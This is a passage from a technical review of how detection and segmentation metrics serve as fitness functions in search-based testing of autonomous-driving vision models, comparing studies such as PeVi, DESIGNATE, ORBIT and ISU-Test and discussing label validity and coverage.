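NDS combines mAP with errors in position, size, speed and other properties. USC alone is barely better than NDS, probably because it scores only objects that the detector found and so ignores misses. Combining the two works much better. This supports measuring dangerous misplacement and also counting misses and false alarms, but the evidence comes from the metric's developers, and other groups would need to repeat it with other planners. The correlations also compare whole detectors, whereas a fitness function compares images for a single detector.

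The new experiment in the 2026 paper changes the training instead of the test. The researchers trained SparseDrive, a model that detects objects and plans a path, with an extra loss that rewards covering the side of each object nearest the car. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, even though NDS, the standard score, also fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%. The recorded traffic in nuScenes can't react to the planned path, so this is weaker evidence than a closed-loop simulation would give.

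The paper also estimates how many collisions a better detection score would prevent at a real junction. Adding roadside sensors improved the safety-weighted score by 7.5 points, which the researchers used a linear model to convert into an estimated drop from 5.48 to 2.67 collisions a year. But they chose the model's correlation of −0.8 themselves, guided by the simulation results, and assumed how much the score typically varies. They acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions, and a correlation between detectors in simulation is not enough to support a forecast for a real road.

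### The assumptions behind the weights

All criticality weights depend on a forecast of how objects will move, and a wrong forecast can give a dangerous missed detection too little weight. Suppose the vehicle follows another car 25 metres ahead at the same speed. The relative velocity is zero, so only the distance counts in Ceccarelli and Montecchi's model, and with a limit of 30 metres the weight is 0.31. If the car in front brakes hard, failing to detect it could be fatal a few seconds later.

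The choice of forecast can change the number of critical misses by a factor of more than 60. Kaul and colleagues first checked for possible collisions by letting every vehicle speed up, brake or swerve within set limits, and found 2,946 critical misses across the three systems in nuScenes. When they assumed a single predicted path for each vehicle, 47 remained. The wide forecast includes oncoming cars that stay in their own lanes, while the narrow one may leave out collisions that a sudden manoeuvre would cause.

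Pedestrians are especially hard to forecast. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) compares six existing criticality measures on simulated scenes. Time to collision identified only 3% of the pedestrians labelled as critical. Another measure, the time between the start of an evasive manoeuvre and the collision, identified 97%, but 91% of its warnings were wrong. The researchers' own measure, which allows for sudden changes of direction, identified 45% with few false warnings. The labels are also uncertain, because criticality has no standard definition and the researchers had to build them from existing measures and predicted paths. A tester who relied on any of these measures could discard images of pedestrians in real danger.

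One reply is that plain FNR also relies on an assumption, that all misses are equally dangerous, which is certainly false, so even a rough weight may be closer to the truth. This reply is strongest when the weights err towards caution. Ceccarelli and Montecchi, for example, give an object full weight when its speed is unknown. But if the weights are so cautious that every object gets a weight near 1, weighted recall becomes almost the same as ordinary recall.

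Testers can also check how much the assumptions matter by repeating the calculation with other limits, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi did with 1,500 combinations. An image that ranks among the worst under most combinations is a good test whatever the right weights are. If its rank depends on one setting, an engineer should look at the scene or run it in closed-loop simulation before discarding it.

The simplest safeguard is to report FNR separately for each group of objects. In the scene with ten pedestrians, a model that misses only the near one has an FNR of 100% for near pedestrians and 0% for distant ones, and the tester doesn't have to decide how much each group should count toward a combined score. This method also works for still photographs, which contain no speeds and often no distances. The size of a stop sign in the image is a rough guide to its distance, so a tester can set a strict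 limit on missed large signs and a looser one on missed small signs, which the camera will capture again as the car gets closer.

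## Building the metric into a search for failing images

Reporting FNR separately for near and distant pedestrians helps engineers analyse the images they already have. They can also use the metric in a genetic search to create new images on which the model fails. The search produces new scenes from the better-scoring ones over many generations.

In 2016, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, in *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks*, used such a search to test PeVi, an industrial system that watches the road through a camera and warns the driver about people or animals ahead. The search works as follows:

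1. Describe a scene by five numbers: the car's speed, and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. The pedestrian starts 20 to 85 metres ahead and moves at 3.5 to 18 km/h.
2. Draw ten random scenes within these limits.
3. Run each scene in a driving simulator, which also simulates the camera, and record what PeVi does.
4. Compute each scene's fitness, where lower values mean a more critical scene.
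5. Select parents by repeatedly drawing two scenes at random and taking the fitter one.
6. Mix the numbers of two parents to create two new scenes that resemble them.
7. Mutate some of the new numbers by adding a small random amount, and set any that leave the permitted range to the nearest limit.
8. Simulate the new scenes, keep the ten best of the old and new ones, and return to step 5.

One simulation took two minutes on average, so a limit of 150 minutes allowed about 75 scenes. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks to predict the fitness, and skipped the simulation when a scene had little chance of ranking among the best. This lowered the average number of simulations per generation from 10 to 7.9. Over 40 runs, the search found scenes that scored significantly better than those found by random sampling, from 30 minutes onwards. In some of these scenes,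 PeVi missed a pedestrian directly in front of the car or gave its warning just before the collision. An expert at the company confirmed that the manual tests had not included these scenes.

The simulator allowed the search to control only the car and the pedestrian, so engineers had to set the weather, light and road shape by hand. A search for the weaknesses of a vision model would ideally vary these too.

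### One pedestrian gives a score of 0 or 1

Each PeVi scene contains one pedestrian, and PeVi's output records only whether the system detected that pedestrian, so FNR can only be 0 or 1 for each scene. Accuracy has the same limitation when a classifier assigns one label to each image.

Suppose a search varies the amount of rain in front of a pedestrian detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5:

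| Rain | Confidence | IoU of the box | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Light | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Heavy | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Very heavy | 0.41 | 0.84 | 1 |

FNR is the same for the first four scenes, although the detector almost misses the pedestrian in heavy rain, so a search that maximises FNR would choose among the four at random. A search that minimises confidence would choose the heavy-rain scene as a parent, and a small mutation could then make the detector miss the pedestrian.

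This matters most when failures are rare. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one scene in a thousand, a first generation of 12 random scenes has a 98.8% chance of containing no miss, in which case all 12 have the same FNR. If the search continued at random for 1,200 scenes, it would still have a 30% chance of finding no miss.

Engineers can make FNR less coarse by scoring ten images of each scene, taken at successive moments. FNR can then take 11 values instead of two, but the search has to process ten times as many images. The gain is small if the detector tends to find the pedestrian in all ten images or in none.

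### Distance, confidence and overlap

The PeVi search uses three scores that change gradually: the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the most dangerous warning area, and the shortest time to collision. None of them depends on whether PeVi detects the pedestrian. The search looks for dangerous situations, and the engineers check afterwards which of them PeVi handled badly. If dark clothing made pedestrians harder to detect, these scores would not steer the search towards it.

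A 2018 study by members of the same group tested an automated emergency braking system and included the detector's certainty in the fitness function. Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues explain in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) that the search maximised certainty because the engineers wanted cases where the system detected the pedestrian and still failed to avoid a collision. Failing to detect the pedestrian would be a fault in the object detector, not the braking system. To test the detector, they would have had to minimise certainty instead. When Nejati and colleagues repeated the study on an automated parking system, they left certainty out because that system doesn't report it.

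McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models*, minimise confidence directly. They add noise to photographs instead of changing scenes, but the same score works for rendered images. For an image with n objects, it is the mean confidence:

mean confidence = (1/n) × Σ conf_i

The mean confidence can hide a missed pedestrian when an image contains several people. Suppose a detector gives four pedestrians a confidence of 0.95 and a fifth 0.10, so the mean is 0.78. In another image, all five have a confidence of 0.70. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses one pedestrian in the first image and nobody in the second, but the search would keep the second because its mean is lower. The lowest confidence in the image, or the lowest among the pedestrians in danger, is a better metric for finding missed pedestrians.

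The search's stopping point should also match the confidence at which the car reacts. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues stop when no object has a confidence above 0.9. If a car reacts to every box above 0.5, an image with an object detected at 0.85 isn't yet a failure, so the search should continue.

The study's fitness function combines a confidence term with two penalties that keep the noise small. If the best score doesn't improve for ten generations, the algorithm raises the weight of the confidence term by 5% and lowers the weights of the penalties by 5%. A scene search could adjust its weights the same way when it has to balance finding failures against another aim, such as keeping the weather realistic.

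IoU is less useful for the detector in the rain, because the box fits almost equally well until the detector stops detecting the pedestrian. It is more useful when the box gradually drifts away from the object, though it stays at 0 once they no longer overlap. IoU works best in segmentation, where even one car can consist of thousands of pixels.

### Car IoU and mean IoU in DESIGNATE

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) describes DESIGNATE, a search method for segmentation models, and tests it on street scenes and images of Mars. For the streets, the search varies the position and direction of a car in the AirSim driving simulator. The simulator produces a map with the correct class of every pixel, and a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns the map into a realistic street image. A GAN pairs a neural network that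 creates images with one that learns to tell them from real ones. The model under test then segments the realistic image, and the software compares the result with the original map.

A model trained on photographs may fail on a simulator's image only because the image looks artificial. The GAN is there to reduce such failures, which are weak evidence of how the model will perform on a real road.

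Attaoui and colleagues recommend that the fitness function be the metric engineers already use to judge the model's reliability. They use the IoU of cars for the street model, because its safety assessment concerns car detection, and mean IoU for the Mars model, where they consider all classes. Both searches minimise the score. Using car IoU prevents an average over many classes from hiding a badly segmented car. However, an image in which the model segments the cars perfectly but misses every pedestrian scores 1, the same as a perfect result, so the search discards it.

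#### The penalty for irrelevant images

A search that minimises IoU will also find images that nobody needs to test. DESIGNATE gives these a penalty score of 2, which is worse than any possible IoU:

fitness = 2 if the image is irrelevant, otherwise car IoU

A street image is irrelevant in any of these cases:

- It contains no car, or cars cover at least 40% of it. The upper limit excludes views such as a close-up of another car's door.
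- The simulated car is off the road.
- The GAN has probably drawn the scene incorrectly.

A Mars image is irrelevant if the sky covers at least 70% of it. The formulas printed in the 2024 paper reverse the conditions on cars and sky, so implementing them as printed would penalise the images that the text calls relevant. Attaoui and Pastore print the Mars formula correctly in their later paper.

To detect errors by the GAN, the software also runs the model on the simulator's own image. Attaoui and colleagues observed that the model usually does better on the GAN's realistic version, so if its IoU on that version is more than 0.1 lower, they assume the GAN made an error, such as leaving out a car, and reject the image. This rule can also reject real failures, such as when the model misses a car because of a realistic shadow that the simulator didn't draw. An image with a car IoU of 0 is kept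 only if the simulator's version scores 0.1 or less.

Excluding images without cars avoids an undefined IoU, but it also prevents the search from finding images in which the model detects a car on an empty road. A team concerned about needless braking would need a second search with a score for false alarms.

A constant penalty also doesn't show which irrelevant scenes are closest to being relevant. In DESIGNATE this does little harm, because an average of only 15 of 1,200 random street images and 169 of 1,200 random Mars images broke the limits on cars or sky. If nearly all random scenes were irrelevant, a penalty that grew with distance from the limit would guide the search better.

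#### A second objective for diversity

Without a reason to look elsewhere, a search may return hundreds of versions of one failure. DESIGNATE therefore has a second fitness function that measures how similar an image is to those already found:

similarity = 2 if d < T, otherwise 1 / (1 + d)

Here d is the distance to the most similar image in an archive of earlier results, and T is a threshold based on the distances between 1,000 random images. The search minimises this score as well. An image at a distance of 19 scores 0.05, and one at 24 scores 0.04.

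The software measures the distance between two images by comparing their features, which it extracts with ResNet50, a network trained to recognise everyday objects. A slight turn of the camera changes almost every pixel without creating a new situation, so the simpler method of counting the pixels that differ would exaggerate the distance.

DESIGNATE combines the two scores with NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm that the PeVi search also uses. NSGA-II doesn't need weights to add the scores together. It ranks one image above another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one:

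| Image | Car IoU | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 |

A and B both rank above C. Neither ranks above the other, because A has the lower IoU and B is less similar to earlier images. Among tied images, NSGA-II favours those whose scores have few close neighbours, which keeps a range of trade-offs between the two scores in the population.

The archive stores the results. A relevant image enters if it is far enough from every image already there. An image that is too similar to an archived one replaces it only if the model does worse on the new image. For example, if the archive contains a parked van with a car IoU of 0.4, a similar view with an IoU of 0.2 replaces it, and one with an IoU of 0.6 is discarded.

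Each run starts from the best of five random populations of 12 scenes and continues for 100 generations.

#### Results on street scenes

Attaoui and colleagues compared DESIGNATE with random scenes, a version of DESIGNATE that minimises car IoU alone, and two existing methods, TACTIC and DeepJanus. TACTIC changes the weather in real photographs, and DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar images of which the model handles only one correctly. They ran each method ten times. They also retrained the model with up to 900 images from each method and tested it again on the 500 real photographs in the Cityscapes validation set.

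| Method | Median car IoU | First quartile of car IoU | Median distance between images | Median car IoU on real photographs after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 0.85 | 0.58 | 10.99 | 0.85 |
| TACTIC | 0.82 | 0.75 | 10.11 | 0.84 |
| DeepJanus | 0.74 | 0.59 | 13.21 | 0.87 |
| Car IoU alone | 0.67 | 0.00 | 12.83 | 0.86 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 0.00 | 14.97 | 0.90 |

The medians of DESIGNATE and random scenes differ modestly. If a tester picks one image from each set at random, the DESIGNATE image has the lower IoU about 61% of the time, which the paper classes as a small effect. The difference is clearer among the lowest scores. The model finds no car pixels in at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's images, compared with between 5% and 25% of the random ones.

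The search on car IoU alone reached the lowest median car IoU but found less varied images. On real photographs, retraining with those images raised the model's median car IoU from 0.82 to 0.86, while retraining with images from DESIGNATE raised it to 0.90. DESIGNATE was also the only method that improved the worst cases, raising the fifth percentile from 0 to 0.34. These results support DESIGNATE's diversity objective, because its more varied images helped the model more than the lowest-scoring images did.

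On Mars, DESIGNATE reached a median mIoU of 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the search on mIoU alone and 0.64 for random scenes.

### Low scores on images that don't matter

DeepJanus has a lower median car IoU than DESIGNATE, but that alone does not make it the better test method. Attaoui and colleagues found that most of its failures showed distant cars that covered only a few pixels. They consider these failures irrelevant because such cars are unlikely to affect what the vehicle does next.

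IoU is very sensitive to small errors on small objects. If the model's outline of a car is one pixel too tight on every side, the IoU is 98% (198² / 200²) for a car of 200 by 200 pixels, but 45% (18 / 40) for a distant car of 8 by 5 pixels. DeepJanus looks for points where a small change in the scene turns a success into a failure, and there are many such points when the car is only a few pixels in size.

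DESIGNATE's relevance rule accepts any image with at least one car pixel, so it doesn't exclude these cases. Engineers could require a minimum size or set a maximum distance. The right limit depends on the operational design domain. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs more than 200 metres to stop from 130 km/h, so a distant car that is harmless in a city can matter on a motorway.

TACTIC produced low scores for a different reason. Its rain and daytime-snow images had a median car IoU of only 10% because the cars were no longer visible, so the model could not have found them and the original labels no longer described the images. The overall first quartile of 0.75 suggests that most of these images are missing from the comparison, although the paper states that all 1,100 were included.

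On Mars, a version of DESIGNATE without the GAN produced the lowest scores, with a median mIoU of 0.32, but Attaoui and colleagues attribute this to the crude look of the simulator's images. Adding these images to the training data raised the model's median mIoU on real Mars images by only 0.02, compared with 0.09 for images from the full method.

Engineers should look at the best-scoring images during the first few generations, before the search uses its whole budget on harmless objects, wrong labels or unrealistic images.

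### Searching without ground truth

A simulator that can't produce ground truth also can't provide an IoU to guide the search. Attaoui and Pastore address this with ORBIT, a 2025 version of DESIGNATE that replaces the comparison with correct labels by one of four other scores:

- **Flipping:** The software mirrors the image and segments it again. The score is the mIoU between this result and the mirrored version of the first result.
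- **Noise:** The software adds random noise to the image. The score is the mIoU between the results with and without noise.
- **Surprise:** The score is the image's surprise adequacy, its departure from the training data.
- **Uncertainty:** The software segments the image five times, switching off different neurons at random each time. The score is the variance of the results.

With flipping, for example, the model might label a region as rock in the original image but as soil in the mirrored one. At least one of the two labels must be wrong, so the low agreement reveals an error without anyone labelling the image by hand. For a model that predicts a steering angle, the noise score is 1 / (1 + difference between the two angles). The score is 1 if noise doesn't change the angle and 0.2 if it changes the angle by 4 degrees.

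Of the four scores, low agreement after flipping or after adding noise suggests a failure, as does high surprise or high uncertainty. The paper's formulas for surprise and uncertainty don't include a change of sign, so anyone who uses them in a search that minimises has to reverse the sign.

Attaoui and Pastore tested the scores on the Mars model. They used the simulator's ground truth to evaluate the images each search found, but not to guide the four new searches. They also retrained the model on these images and tested it on real ones.

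| Fitness | Median mIoU of the images found | Median mIoU after retraining | 5th percentile after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Surprise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Uncertainty | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| mIoU with ground truth | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Random scenes | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

Searches using flipping, noise or surprise found images about as difficult as those from the search with ground truth. Flipping had a slightly lower median, but by the paper's measure of effect size the difference was too small to matter in practice. Uncertainty did little better than random scenes. Attaoui and Pastore suggest this is because an uncertain model can still be right, whereas if a model gives two contradictory answers, at least one must be wrong.

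The images that the flipping search found were harder for the model than random simulated ones but not harder than real ones. Before retraining, the model's median mIoU was 0.44 on both these images and the real test images. Engineers therefore need the model's score on ordinary real images as a baseline before they call a generated image unusually difficult.

Consistency scores can't reveal an error that the model makes on both the original and the mirrored image. If it labels every rock as soil in both, the two results agree perfectly and the search discards the image. For the same reason, a model that labels everything as soil would pass every such test.

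Flipping also works only if a mirrored image has a mirrored answer. This is true of rocks and sand, but not of road signs, since a mirrored left-turn sign means the opposite and the letters on a mirrored stop sign are reversed. The model must also be able to handle mirrored or noisy images. Attaoui and Pastore retrained theirs for 20 rounds on a mixture of normal and altered images before using either score.

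ORBIT doesn't need ground truth during the search, but someone still has to label the resulting images before they can serve as tests or training data. The flipping search produced an archive of 740 images on average. Attaoui and Pastore suggest grouping similar images and labelling about five from each group to see how serious the errors are. In one of their analyses, the images from the flipping searches formed 26 groups, so engineers would label about 130 images. To retrain the model, they would have to label the whole archive.

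### Fitness for models that answer in words

Models that describe a scene in words have no boxes or pixel labels to compare. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) presents ISU-Test, which renders the inside of a car and varies features such as the driver's pose, the seat belt, the luggage and the light. Because the software sets these features itself, it knows the right answer to questions about them. For C questions, the fitness is the weighted share of correct answers:

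fitness = (1/C) × Σ w_i × (1 if answer i is correct, otherwise 0)

The weights let engineers include the harm of an error in an image's score. Suppose a question about a child has a weight of 1.0, one about the seat belt 0.8, and one about the colour of the driver's shirt 0.1. If all three answers are right, the score is 1.9 / 3, or 0.63. It falls to 0.60 if the model gets only the shirt wrong and to 0.30 if it only overlooks the child. A search that minimises the score will therefore generate new scenes from the one where the model overlooks the child. With a failure threshold of 0.5, only that scene counts as a failure.

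Free descriptions are harder to score. ISU-Test fills a sentence template with the true features and uses four measures of text similarity to compare the result with the model's description. Two measures, BLEU and METEOR, mainly compare words and phrases, and the other two compare numerical representations of the text's meaning. A description counts as a failure only if all four scores are at or below their thresholds. This rule could miss short but dangerous errors, such as "a bag on the front seat" instead of "a baby on the front seat", because most of the sentence still matches.

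ISU-Test measures diversity by comparing the features of scenes rather than their images. It counts the categorical features that differ, such as whether the seat belt is on, and adds the scaled differences in numerical features. The emergency braking study used a looser definition, in which two scenes were distinct if a single input value differed even slightly. ISU-Test reached failure rates up to ten times as high as random scenes and, by its own coverage measure, covered up to 3.6 times as much of the range of possible scenes or failures.

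### Comparing metrics in the same search

The ORBIT experiment comes close to a controlled comparison of fitness functions, because it keeps the model, simulator and search algorithm the same and changes only the score. But its four new scores are substitutes for ground truth. Neither ORBIT nor DESIGNATE repeats a search with pixel-level FNR, precision or accuracy in place of IoU, so the results don't show how much the choice among standard metrics changes the failures a search finds.

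The choice of metric can change which parents the search favours. Suppose the model misses 20% of a car's pixels in one image, and in another it finds the whole car but also mislabels a surrounding area half the car's size as car. The IoU is 0.80 in the first image and 0.67 in the second, so a search that minimises IoU ranks the second image higher, while one that maximises the share of missed car pixels ranks the first higher.

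A fair experiment would give each metric the same starting scenes and budget, and repeat every search several times. It would also need a separate measure of success, since each search will tend to do best on its own metric. Either the number of missed objects in the car's path or the improvement on real images after retraining would be suitable.

A quicker check is to save the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives for every image that a search evaluates, including the discarded ones. Engineers can then rank the images by another metric without rerunning the model. If the top images change, they should run a second search with that metric, because the first search may never have reached the scenes that would rank highest under it.

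## Judging new test data by the change in the score

Engineers also get new test images from test drives, public datasets and image-editing software, and have to decide which ones to keep. Sahu and Carlan propose a process for this, modelled on the defect-based testing of ordinary software. A software tester who is worried about division by zero, for example, deliberately enters a zero as the divisor. For a vision model, the process has four steps:

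1. Choose a data-quality measure, or a method of producing images, and identify the class of defect it addresses. A measure of how many weather conditions the images cover, for instance, addresses failures in missing weather.
2. Apply the measure to the test set. If the result is below the target, add images until it reaches the target.
3. Score the model on the new images with a fitness function, such as FNR. If the model does worse than on the original set, the new images are effective tests.
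4. If other classes of defect remain, choose another measure and repeat.

To start, the engineers need an initial test set and the system's safety requirements, from which they derive the targets. They use the data-quality measure to decide where to look for images and the fitness function to decide which ones to keep.

A set that passes step 3 is good, but not necessarily adequate. If the engineers' list of safety-critical defect classes includes snow, sensor noise and low sun, a thousand images of snowy stop signs may be a very good test set but still inadequate. The definition of adequacy depends on the list being complete, since a set can count as adequate even if it lacks a class of defect that nobody thought of. Sahu and Carlan therefore add a runtime monitor, software that checks for unfamiliar images while the system operates.

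### Covering combinations of conditions

For step 1, Sahu and Carlan use k-projection coverage. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) developed it in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* because covering every combination of conditions is infeasible. With 20 conditions that have three possible values each, there are 3²⁰, or 3,486,784,401, combinations. If k is 2, the test set only has to include every pair of values from two different conditions. There are 1,710 such pairs, and one image can cover many of them.

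*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes the open-source toolbox that Sahu and Carlan use. Its example has five conditions: three kinds of weather, day or night, two lanes, three road curvatures, and a dry or wet surface. These form 72 combinations and 57 pairs of values. Six photographs of a motorway near Munich cover at most six of the 72 combinations (8.3%) but 32 of the 57 pairs (56%). The software suggests the next image to collect, a cloudy night in the inner lane on a dry right-hand bend, which would cover seven more pairs. Engineers can also rule out impossible pairs, such as sunny weather at night.

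A test set can cover every pair of conditions and still miss a dangerous combination of three. It might include night with rain, night with a bend and rain with a bend, but no rainy bend at night. Sahu and Carlan also point out that a single image is enough to cover a pair. Weights can correct this second problem. In the 2018 definition, a pair needs as many images as the product of its two conditions' weights, so if rain and night each have a weight of 3, the set needs nine images of rainy nights.

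Coverage also depends on which conditions the engineers list. If they add fog to the three kinds of weather in the motorway example, the number of pairs rises from 57 to 66, and the coverage of an unchanged set of images falls from 100% to 86%.

### Stop signs and railway tracks

Sahu and Carlan tried the process on two models. The first recognises stop signs, and its initial test set came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which covers 43 types of sign. They scored it by FNR because a missed stop sign may cause a more severe accident than a false alarm. The second model segments railway scenes. They trained it on 4,200 images from RailSem19, a collection recorded from trains and trams, and tested it on 1,000. They scored it by mean IoU (mIoU), the standard metric for segmentation.

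| Model | Change to the images | Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Simulated snow | FNR | 3.33% | 32.6% |
| Stop signs | Synthesis for neuron coverage | FNR | 3.33% | 98.33% |
| Stop signs | Adversarial noise | False positive rate | Not given | 25.82% |
| Railway | Simulated fog | mIoU | 57.68% | 43.87% |
| Railway | Gaussian noise | mIoU | 57.89% | 4.83% |

The railway test set covered 712 of 714 label pairs, or 99.7%, but the weather labels were only sunny, rainy and cloudy. Sahu and Carlan noticed that fog was missing and added it artificially to all the test images. The drop of almost 14 points therefore came from a condition whose absence did not lower the coverage score.

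The choice of FNR is justified by the harm an error can cause, but the choice of mIoU is justified only by common practice. Sahu and Carlan list 20 labels for the railway scenes, including sky, vegetation and fences. If mIoU averages over 20 classes and the IoU for rails alone falls from 60% to zero, mIoU falls by only three points. The drop in mIoU in fog could reflect lost rails or badly outlined trees, so a tester should also report the IoU of the track.

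Sahu and Carlan altered existing images because collecting new ones takes a lot of work, but they recommend collecting real images for actual projects. Altered images do make the comparison cleaner, because the foggy and clear sets show the same tracks from the same angles, so the added fog explains the whole difference in the score. Photographs of other tracks in real fog might have been harder partly because the rails were more overgrown.

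The two researchers also tested a runtime monitor on the stop-sign model. The monitor compares the neurons an image activates with the patterns recorded during training and rejects images that match none of them. Among the snowy images it let through, FNR was 7.9%. A tester needs to know how many images the monitor rejected to interpret this figure. If it rejects 90 of 100 snowy signs and the model misses one of the other ten, FNR is 10%, but the car has recognised only nine of the 100 signs.

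### Writing the acceptance rule

Sahu and Carlan make several slips that would cause trouble in a real test plan. They describe the rise in FNR as a drop, and in step 3 they state that new data contain critical scenarios if the fitness value is lower than on the initial set. That rule is correct for mIoU, but FNR rises when the model does worse. A program that applied the rule literally to FNR would reject the snowy images and accept easy ones on which FNR fell to 1%.

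Engineers can avoid this by converting every metric into an error E for which higher is worse, such as FNR itself or 1 − mIoU. They then accept a new batch if

E(new images) − E(original images) ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum change that they set before the test. The difference is 29.3 percentage points for snow and 13.8 for fog.

Unlike the other stop-sign tests, the test with adversarial noise uses the false positive rate. This is the right metric because the test's images contain no stop signs. The noise comes from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which calculates small pixel changes that push the model towards a wrong answer, in this case reporting a stop sign. The paper gives no false positive rate for the unaltered images, so a reader can't tell how much of the 25.82% is due to the attack. Engineers should record both rates on the original set before they add anything.

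The table and text also differ slightly. With Gaussian noise, mIoU is 4.83% in the table and 4.93% in the text. With the monitor and adversarial noise, the false positive rate is 22.5% in the table and 22.4% in the text, which labels it an FNR. The railway model has two reported starting values, 57.68% and 57.89%. None of this changes the conclusions, but a difference of 0.2 points could change whether a batch with a result close to δ passes. It's safer to have one script calculate every figure and store each one with the model version, the image list and the thresholds.

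### Checking that the images are realistic

A worse score may be due more to the new images than to the model. Engineers should rule out unrealistic images, wrong labels and many images that expose the same weakness.

The railway model was almost useless on the images with Gaussian noise, where its mIoU was about 5%. A program that labelled every pixel as vegetation would score 2% if vegetation covered 40% of the images and there were 20 classes. A score this low is a reason to check whether the train's camera can produce that much noise, because the finding is important only if it can. Engineers can check by measuring the noise in real recordings, especially those made at night.

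The relevant kinds of noise depend on where the system operates. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez et al., 2020) describes a detector for pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. Simulated noise reduced the detector's confidence by 95% on average. The developers then trained two new models, one more robust to weather and one more robust to camera noise. They chose the second because camera noise can affect any camera, while snow and haze reach only those near the tunnel's entrance and exit.

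The same study shows that different kinds of noise can cause opposite errors. In a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, Gaussian noise reduced the model's confidence by about 50% on images of diseased eyes but only 10% on healthy ones. Salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters black and white dots over the image, reduced it by about 80% on healthy eyes and 5% on diseased ones. The developers suspected that Gaussian noise hid the lesions, while the dots looked like small lesions. Such large drops in confidence can lead to misses with Gaussian noise and false alarms with salt-and-pepper noise, so a tester who scored both batches by FNR might discard the second as harmless.

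Simulated weather is harder to judge than camera noise. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a uniform grey layer over the image would not test the same effect. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg found that another network trained on the German traffic signs was robust to simulated haze and fog but weak against simulated snow. This agrees with Sahu and Carlan's result for snow, but both tests used the same toolbox, so the way it draws snow could be partly responsible. Testing on a small set of real photographs of snowy signs would help settle whether it is.

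*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) recommends judging realism case by case, because behaviour on synthetic images doesn't necessarily predict behaviour on real ones. It uses a jury of vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, to assess whether the rain looks real and whether the objects are still in place. It also uses a statistical comparison to measure how much the synthetic images as a group differ from real ones.

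People can also check the test images, and software can reduce their work. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that separates valid from invalid test images by combining several measures of how much an altered image differs from its original. A person labels a limited number of images to improve the classifier, a method called active learning. On average, its accuracy was at least 12.9% higher than that of the baseline methods.

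When a generative model produces the new weather, the engineers can have it generate clear-weather versions of the same scenes as a further control. If the vision model also does much worse on those, the generator's own distortions explain part of the drop in its score.

### Checking the labels

An altered image normally keeps the label of its original, although the alteration may have hidden or removed the object. How often this happens can vary between tasks. In a human study for *DILLEMA* (2025), a method that alters photographs with generative models, assessors found that 299 of 300 altered ImageNet images still matched their labels. For driving scenes, assessors reported that vehicles were still there in all 24 usable answers, but pedestrians in only 11 of 13 (84.6%).

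A removed pedestrian counts as a miss even for a perfect detector. If u is the share of labelled objects that are no longer visible, and the detector misses all of these, then

measured FNR = u + (1 − u) × FNR on visible objects

With a u of 15.4%, as in the 13 driving scenes, a detector that really misses 3.33% of pedestrians would have a measured FNR of 18.2%, which a team could mistake for a serious weakness. Thirteen answers are too few for a reliable estimate of u, but they are enough to justify checking pedestrian labels separately.

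The formula also shows how many labels would have to be wrong to explain a result. For the stop-sign model to reach 32.6% without getting any worse on visible signs, the snow would have to hide 30% of the signs. A person could check this by looking at 100 of the images. Bad labels alone could explain the 98.33% on synthesised images only if people couldn't see the sign in 98% of them. Sahu and Carlan don't report such a check. It matters most for the synthesised images, because the synthesis aimed to produce missing neuron patterns, and an image can produce such a pattern without resembling a road sign.

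Assessors need to be able to answer "unsure", as well as yes or no, when asked whether an image's original label still applies. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) measures the share of images on which people are unsure, and treats a high share as a sign that the images may be invalid. It also asks people to rate realism from 0 to 1, since a cartoon of a stop sign has the right label but is arguably not a valid test. Engineers should remove images with wrong labels before they calculate the change in FNR. Images in which real weather makes a sign unrecognisable to people belong in a separate group, because the car still has to respond safely in that weather.

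### Checking for one repeated weakness

A large fall in the score may come from a single weakness. If snow makes the stop-sign model miss 32.6% of signs, FNR on the snowy images is 32.6% whether the engineers add 100 of them or 10,000, as long as the images are equally hard. The larger batch costs more to label, and the engineers may learn nothing new from it.

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, therefore count faults instead of wrong predictions, using clusters of similar failures as Zhang and colleagues do. An image-recognition network extracts the visual features of each wrongly classified image, software compresses these features, and a clustering algorithm groups similar images. A test set detects a fault if it contains at least one image from its cluster. The fault detection rate (FDR) is

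FDR = number of faults detected / number of known faults

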